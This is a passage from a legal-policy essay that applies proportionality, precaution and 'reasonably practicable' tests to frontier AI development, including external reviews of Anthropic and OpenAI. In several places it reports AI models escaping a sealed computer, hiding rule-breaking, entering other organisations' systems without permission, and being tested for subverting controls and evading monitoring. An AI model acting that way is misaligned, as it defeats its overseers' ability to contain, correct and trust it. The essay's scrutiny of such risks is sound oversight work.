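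This ruling would still allow some activities that might kill people, such as driving. Nobody chooses who will die on the roads, whereas the minister would have picked out a particular group and killed them deliberately. Releasing a risky AI model is more like opening a road in this respect. The ruling would matter if someone defended a plan that knowingly sacrificed identifiable people, such as testing a dangerous system on one town's power supply because the lessons might save many others. A judge applying the ruling would not need to know how many people the plan might save.

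Alexy finds absolute limits of this kind problematic, although his terms allow for them when a principle has infinite general importance, which makes *Q* infinite too. Alexy (2015) is puzzled that German judges say they never balance dignity. He argues that if a competing principle had greater weight under the constitution, it would be a contradiction for dignity to take precedence.

That argument works only if every conflict can be settled by weighing. Someone who thinks the state may not kill its own innocent citizens can say that the number of spectators is no reason to kill the passengers, without claiming that the 100 passengers outweigh the 50,000 spectators. She could afterwards express her conclusion in the formula by setting one term to infinity, but the formula would not have helped her reach it.

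### Can anyone weigh rights?

Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, took this objection further. He asked in the title of a 2009 article whether proportionality was an assault on human rights, and he accused its supporters of pretending that balancing is "totally extraneous to any moral reasoning". Alexy quotes and rejects this charge in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*. The objection is that a judge who weighs each side can skip the question of whether the state may treat a person that way at all. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a different objection, that there are no rational standards for weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit.

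Alexy answers that his formula depends on moral reasoning. The judges in the *Titanic* case could not have rated the harm as serious without explaining why it is humiliating to call a disabled man a cripple. In his view, the formula orders such arguments and makes it clear which ones a judge has left out.

He answers the charge that free speech and personal honour have no common measure by saying that judges compare how much each matters from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing them directly. If people differ about how much each matters, he takes that as ordinary disagreement, not as evidence that the two can't be compared.

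His first answer is a persuasive defence of careful judges, although a careless judge can still write "serious" and "moderate" and appear to have settled the matter. The second works less well for AI risk because it relies on a shared constitution, and no single legal order covers both the people who get most of the benefits and everyone who bears the risk. For example, a model trained in California can endanger a farmer in Kenya who has no vote in California and no rights under its constitution.

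In another way, AI risk is easier to balance than these disputes, because there are lives on both sides. Developers often defend speed by pointing to diseases that AI may cure. Comparing 100,000 deaths from delay with 50,000 expected deaths from an attack doesn't require a theory of value. People disagree about whether either number is right, and whether it matters that nobody asked those at risk.

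### Acting before there is proof

Regulators of medicines, mines and chemicals have faced uncertain dangers for much longer than human rights courts have, and they have their own legal tests. In the EU, the precautionary principle lets authorities act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it exists.

The EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) gave the leading judgment, *Pfizer* (case T-13/99), in September 2002. The EU had withdrawn its permission for virginiamycin, an antibiotic fed to farm animals to make them grow faster, because bacteria might become resistant to it and spread to people. Pfizer, which made the drug, argued that the authorities had misjudged the science and misapplied the precautionary principle. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by the UN Environment Programme.

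The judges held that authorities need not have conclusive evidence of whether a risk is real or how serious it would be. But a measure may not rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on scientifically unverified conjecture. *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's case law, explains that authorities must first carry out a risk assessment that considers both the probability and severity of the harm.

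This standard and Alexy's formula treat poor evidence differently. Under this standard, a regulator may act without proof once a risk is more than hypothetical. AI-assisted hacking would easily qualify, since testers have measured what Mythos Preview and similar models can do. Human extinction is a harder case. Mythos Preview did escape from a sealed computer, and its early versions did try to hide rule-breaking, but a regulator would still have to explain how such behaviour could lead to extinction and estimate, at least roughly, how likely that is.

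The principle determines only when an authority may act. Proportionality limits how far the measure may go, although EU judges review such technical choices lightly.

### "Reasonably practicable"

British safety law requires employers to justify leaving out a precaution. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Board argued that propping up every road in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal ruled against it because the question was whether to secure the roads that needed it, and the Board had not worked out the risk and the cost for the place where the man died. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer may leave out a precaution only if it shows that the sacrifice would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

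Lawyers now summarise the British rule as keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Suppose there is a 2 in 1,000 chance each year that attackers use a model to kill 1,000 people, and a safeguard would halve that chance. It would save one life a year on average. If a regulator values that life at €2 million, ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires the safeguard only if it costs no more than €2 million a year. Under the British rule, the developer would probably have to adopt it even at €5 million a year, but could refuse at €200 million.

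The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published rough limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

| Yearly risk of death | How the regulator treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk | Intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances |
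| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The AI Act has a similar structure. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares the Act's banned uses to the intolerable zone, its high-risk uses to the middle zone, and its minimal-risk uses to the broadly acceptable zone. Unlike the Act's categories, the British zones have numbers attached.

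These limits distinguish the two catastrophes that Alexy's formula scored the same. A yearly 1-in-10 chance of killing everyone is a thousand times the limit for the public, and no developer could defend it by saying that more safety would be expensive. A yearly chance of 1 in 10 million counts as broadly acceptable. Even a 10% chance spread evenly over a century, about 1 in 1,000 a year, is ten times the limit.

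That last result is hard to believe, since a yearly 1-in-10-million chance of human extinction still means 800 deaths a year on average. The limits in the table apply to the risk to one person, and the judges in *Bridges* also considered one person at a time. The Executive therefore added a separate limit for large accidents, under which an industrial site should have no more than a 1-in-5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. Fifty deaths at that rate average 0.01 deaths a year. The Executive did not have human extinction in mind, so nobody should simply scale the figure up. But it shows that a safety regulator can limit the risk of many simultaneous deaths more strictly than the same risk to one person.

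The British rule would suit many decisions that frontier developers make. For Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview before wide internal use, the question would be whether the burden of a second day, or a second week, would have been grossly disproportionate to the added safety. The necessity step usually requires a challenger to point to an alternative that achieves as much, whereas under the British rule the alternative is the same activity with one more precaution, and the company has to accept some loss.

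The *Edwards* rule is hard to apply to AI catastrophes because nobody has accident statistics for them, whereas a mine owner can count past roof falls. British inspectors seldom demand a full calculation and mostly ask whether a company follows established good practice. Frontier AI has little established practice so far, as the low scores in Stelling and colleagues' comparison with older industries suggest. A developer that can't estimate a risk also can't show that a precaution costs too much, so it would lose under the rule. This gives developers a strong incentive to measure risks, but a court would still need some limit on which precautions a regulator may demand.

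### Whether states have to act

Both tests apply once a government has decided to regulate. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges governments to do so. They start from the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. They add that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, so a state can't use scientific uncertainty to excuse inaction. They conclude that states must regulate to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, because experts generally agree that this risk is above zero and extinction is irreversible. In their view, existing rules, including the AI Act, do not address the risk directly.

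In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living beside it. The court held that states must regulate dangerous activities, whether public or private. The Turkish authorities had received an expert report warning of such an explosion two years before it happened, but no comparable report describes how an AI system would cause human extinction.

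The other steps are more doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact scope of the precautionary principle. "Above zero" is too low a threshold, because almost any imaginable disaster has some chance of happening. Under *Pfizer*, authorities need a scientific assessment before they may act, so it would be strange if they had a duty to act without one. The argument is much stronger for dangers that governments have already tested for, such as models that help people break into hospital computers.

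If courts accepted such a duty, it would also help regulators defend their rules when developers sue. A government could argue that it was protecting the right to life, which weighs more than a company's freedom to do business. The duty would not settle how strict the rules should be. In the climate cases, judges required states to act but left them a wide choice of means, and they would probably do the same here. Citizens would have a good case against a government that had never assessed the danger, but a much weaker one if it had done so and chosen light rules.

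## What the cases share and where AI safety differs

The table compares the main claims that a practice was necessary or could not be avoided.

| Who made the claim | Aim as stated | Alternative considered | Who had to prove what | Who checked the evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European governments, on data retention | Fighting serious crime | Targeted retention; quick freeze | Governments: that a narrower rule would not be enough | CJEU judges, with few statistics | Rejected for ordinary crime, with later exceptions |
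| US officials, on the NSA's phone records | Preventing terrorism | FBI requests to phone companies | No formal burden; the board looked for changed outcomes | PCLOB, using secret files | Board advised ending the programme |
| British agencies, on bulk powers | National security | Targeted interception, informants, individual requests | No formal burden; agencies supplied case studies | Anderson's cleared team | Case proven for three of four powers |
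| Meta, on advertising | A personalised, free network | A network without tracking; consent | Meta: each legal ground it relied on | CJEU on the law, German courts on the facts | Rejected without consent |
| Meta, on AI training | An assistant adapted to regional customs | Synthetic or anonymised data; AI chats only | Meta, but only that its case was credible | Cologne judges, largely from Meta's own statements | Accepted |
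| OpenAI, on copyrighted text | "Today's leading" models | Century-old books | Nobody | Teams that trained models on permitted text | Broad claim disproved, narrow claim open |
| Virus researchers | A written research question | Safer experiments | Applicants: that no safer method was as good | An anonymous HHS panel | Two of four projects approved with changes; a funding ban since 2026 |
| The Netherlands, on emissions | Meeting the EU-wide target | A cut of at least 25% | The state: that a smaller cut was enough | Dutch courts, using an international standard | Rejected |
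| Anthropic, on Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Better programming; safer software | Filtered training; restricted access | Nobody | AISI and Epoch AI, on the abilities only | Anthropic restricted the model, then released a filtered one |
| The US government, on withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security | Narrower limits | In practice, nobody | Only the government and Anthropic | Government lifted the order after 18 days |
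| Frontier developers, on pace | The benefits of AI; a careful company in the lead | Stopping alone; a joint slowdown | Nobody so far | Forecasters, using public data | Undecided |

### What decided them

Hardly any party lost because its aim was illegitimate. Fighting crime, preventing terrorism and even making money all counted as legitimate aims. The wording of the aim mattered more, because it determined what could count as an alternative. OpenAI's aim was too broad to test, and Meta's was so narrow that it left little choice of data. The virus researchers' question at least let reviewers compare methods.

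Challengers did best when they proposed an alternative that somebody was already using. The FBI, for example, was already asking phone companies for suspects' records. In the Cologne case, by contrast, nobody had built Meta's assistant from synthetic data, and the court accepted that doing so would make it worse. Targeted retention is an exception, because the CJEU counted it against the governments even though hardly any country had tried it. The burden of proof probably explains much of the difference. The CJEU required governments to justify retaining everyone's data, while the Cologne judges had eleven days to rule and asked Meta only for a credible case.

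The American board and Anderson both read secret files and reached opposite conclusions about similar powers, so independent access to the evidence did not favour one side. But both could ask what a programme had added to ordinary methods, which is the question that matters at the necessity step. Where no outsider could ask it, the party in control mostly decided for itself, as Anthropic did about when to release Fable 5 and the Commerce Department did about when to let it return.

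Eleven cases picked for their interest can't show how much each factor mattered, especially since several factors changed at once. They also can't show whether a test that works for phone records would work for AI safety, and there are at least seven reasons to doubt that it would.

### Developers are private companies

Rights law mainly binds states. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that protecting fundamental rights is primarily the state's duty. Private companies generally don't have to give reasons for doing what the law allows. Since a bakery doesn't have to prove that it needs a second oven, it may seem odd to ask OpenAI to prove that it needs a larger model.

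The same premise supports the best reply. A state that has to protect people may set conditions for companies that endanger them, including a necessity test. The GDPR already applies such a test to companies that process personal data without consent, and HHS applied one to scientists who had no right to a grant. A government could attach a similar condition to a licence, a public contract or time on a publicly funded supercomputer.

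A state that loses in court has to change its law, but at present a developer that fails the test because it has no good answer about alternatives can carry on training. The test could fit a private company well enough, but a legislature or a customer would have to impose it first.

### The aim of general-purpose AI is open-ended

The swimming pool's manager wanted fewer thefts, which anyone could count. A frontier developer can't list everything its next model is for, because users keep finding new uses. Unless the developer defines an aim, nobody can say whether a smaller model would have achieved it.

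Examining each decision separately, as with Mythos Preview, avoids part of this problem. A court could also ask what the new model is meant to do that the current one can't. If a developer answered "find drug candidates that current models miss", others could compare that with what a specialised chemistry model can do.

Sometimes a company's real aim is to find out what a larger model can do. The necessity step is then of little use, because no other method would answer that question, and the decision depends on balancing. The developer could still define how much risk it will accept without knowing what the model will be used for. But Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, often because the companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

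### Nobody has tried the alternatives at full size

The models trained on permitted text, or on data that left out dangerous biology, were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A developer can fairly say that a method that works at seven billion parameters may fail at the size of the leading models, and that developers shouldn't have to pay for a very expensive full-sized experiment to satisfy a critic.

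Paired tests on small models would cost much less. If a full training run costs €1 billion, a pair of models trained at a thousandth of that budget each would cost €2 million in total, and a pair at a hundredth each would cost €20 million. Both pairs together would cost about 2% as much as the full run. Adding a pair at a tenth of the budget each would bring the total to €222 million, which is a lot to ask unless the danger is serious.

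Small experiments can mislead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. But this uncertainty affects the developer's preferred method as much as the alternative. A company that dismisses a small test of a safer method because scale might change the result can't then rely on tests of its last model to predict that the next one will be safe.

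### The harm falls on nobody in particular

The swimmer knew that the camera would film her, but nobody knows in advance who would die if attackers used a model to shut down a hospital, so nobody can easily go to court as the victim. People may struggle to do so even after the harm has happened. Orwat and colleagues note that people affected by automated decisions often can't detect, prove or contest the result, because they can't see the criteria or compare their treatment with other people's.

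Courts have decided cases without a named victim when a measure affects everyone. Digital Rights Ireland did not have to find a customer whose phone records had caused her serious harm, and the Swiss women's association did not have to say which member would die in a heatwave. A regulator doesn't need a claimant, as the HHS reviews show.

More seriously, AI safety lacks the opponent who proposes alternatives in a rights case. If nobody represents the people at risk, the developer will probably compare its plan with doing nothing, or with an alternative it can easily dismiss. British courts face a related problem with secret intelligence, so they use security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to argue for a person who isn't allowed to see the evidence. A regulator could similarly pay a technical team to find the strongest alternative and argue for it.

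### A court would act too late

The CJEU annulled the Data Retention Directive eight years after the EU adopted it, and phone companies could still delete the records they had kept. But if someone steals a model's weights or uses the model to start an epidemic, no court ruling can undo the harm. Orwat and colleagues treat the difficulty of recognising and repairing harm afterwards as one of the main reasons for regulating in advance.

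However, the necessity test can be applied before any lawsuit. HHS applied it before anyone made the virus, and European data protection regulators want developers to apply it before training. An inspection just before release would be late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers' intentions, would get work from earlier access, but its point about timing is sound.

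Outsiders have begun to examine AI systems earlier. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

An early review prevents more harm but has less evidence, because before training nobody has measured what the model can do. By the time it has been measured, the danger already exists. Reviewing each decision separately helps, because a reviewer can accept limited evidence for training and ask for more before the company's staff begin to use the model.

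### The developer holds the evidence

An outsider who wants to compare a model with a milder alternative usually needs the developer's data, test results and unreleased models. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence so far of how much outsiders can check when they depend on the developer for this material.

Anthropic's August report dealt partly with misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic based the rating on claims including that its models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from milder forms.

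In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

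They could not confirm much beyond that. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

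If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, METR's agreement becomes less reassuring with every more capable model, and Anthropic intends to build those. The review also concerned the size of the risk, which belongs to balancing. Jurkovic and colleagues did not ask whether Anthropic could have got the same benefits from a less dangerous model.

In May, METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on an earlier report. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but said that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Other evidence, including its own tests of the model, convinced METR. If Anthropic had carried the burden of proof in court with only its report, it could have lost even if its claim was true.

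### What the public can see

In November METR published a closer look at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could not follow most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

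That is a respectable reason, particularly for a company that wants the field to slow down. But secrecy can also make a company look better. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, but many readers would have imagined a smaller number.

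A court could deal with much of this through the burden of proof. Evidence that a developer shows to nobody should not count in its favour. If the developer shows it only to a trusted reviewer, as the agencies did when they showed Anderson their files, it can count as long as the reviewer may say which conclusions depend on it. METR had negotiated that right for its November reviews.

Having to hand over records can also help the developer. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff, while assembling material for METR, came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident among them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as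 severe.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October, METR staff have worked inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment and workspace, and that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, points out that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. These terms are better than those of the misalignment review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

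OpenAI followed in November with narrower terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
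- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Within that run, it chooses its own priorities.
- Transluce is spending six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

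*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the assessors may say so and explain how this limits their conclusions. A judge could treat such a refusal as a reason to doubt the company's account. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

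In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

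Some critics think even better access would not be enough. Before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and close social ties to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison is generous, because bank supervisors have legal authority and METR does not. But METR's published criticisms of Anthropic's evidence count against the suspicion that it approves whatever it is shown.

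The assignments also fall short for a necessity test. They cover how models behave and whether OpenAI would catch them misbehaving, and a single training run provides nothing to compare against. An assessor with the same access could ask the company for a paired test.

Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. Some of that evidence will have to stay secret, but a comparison between two small research models should rarely reveal much that is dangerous.

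### Companies would weigh rights against their own profit

A proportionality test gives a lot of power to whoever applies it. A developer that assesses itself defines the aim, chooses which alternatives to consider, and decides whether the benefit is worth the harm. It also receives much of the benefit, while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer €50 million and prevent €200 million of expected damage, but only €10 million of that damage would fall on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. The safeguard is worthwhile for society, but a developer that counts only its own costs and losses will reject it, even if all its figures are accurate.

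Orwat and colleagues raise a version of this problem about the first draft of the EU's AI Act, which let most providers of high-risk systems assess and certify themselves. They say that balancing conflicting values and choosing an acceptable level of risk are among the most critical decisions in such regulation, and warn of a lack of democratic legitimacy. Developers' internal checks are often weak too. In the safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues studied, seven of twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause.

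In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly put safety ahead of revenue. He cites its support for California's SB-53 and its strict filters against biological weapons, and he defends the company's weaker promises about pausing as necessary flexibility. The examples are good evidence that profit doesn't decide everything at Anthropic, but they don't establish that the company strikes the right balance, because it chose which sacrifices to make and how large they would be.

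Taking every judgement away from developers would also go too far. They know their models best, and officials have interests of their own, as people suspected in the case of the June order against Anthropic. Developers can run the comparisons between methods needed to test necessity, because outsiders can check whether a safer model performed worse. Balancing means deciding how much worse performance the public should accept for the sake of safety, and that decision should be made by someone who neither profits from the model nor competes with it.

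### Questions for a developer

A reviewer who wanted to test a developer's claim of necessity could begin with these questions:

- Which decision is the developer defending: training the model, keeping a dangerous ability, using the model internally, or releasing it?
- What is the aim, in words that would let an outsider tell whether the model has achieved it?
- What does that aim require that the developer's current models can't do?
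- Which less harmful methods did the developer test, at what sizes, and how much worse were the results?
- How much loss of performance would it accept for a safer method, and did it set that figure before it saw the results?
- If it says that rivals would go ahead anyway, which rivals, how soon, and has it offered to hold back together with them?
- Who outside the company saw the evidence, and which conclusions depend on material that the public can't see?
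- What finding would make the developer stop, and who could make it stop if it refused?
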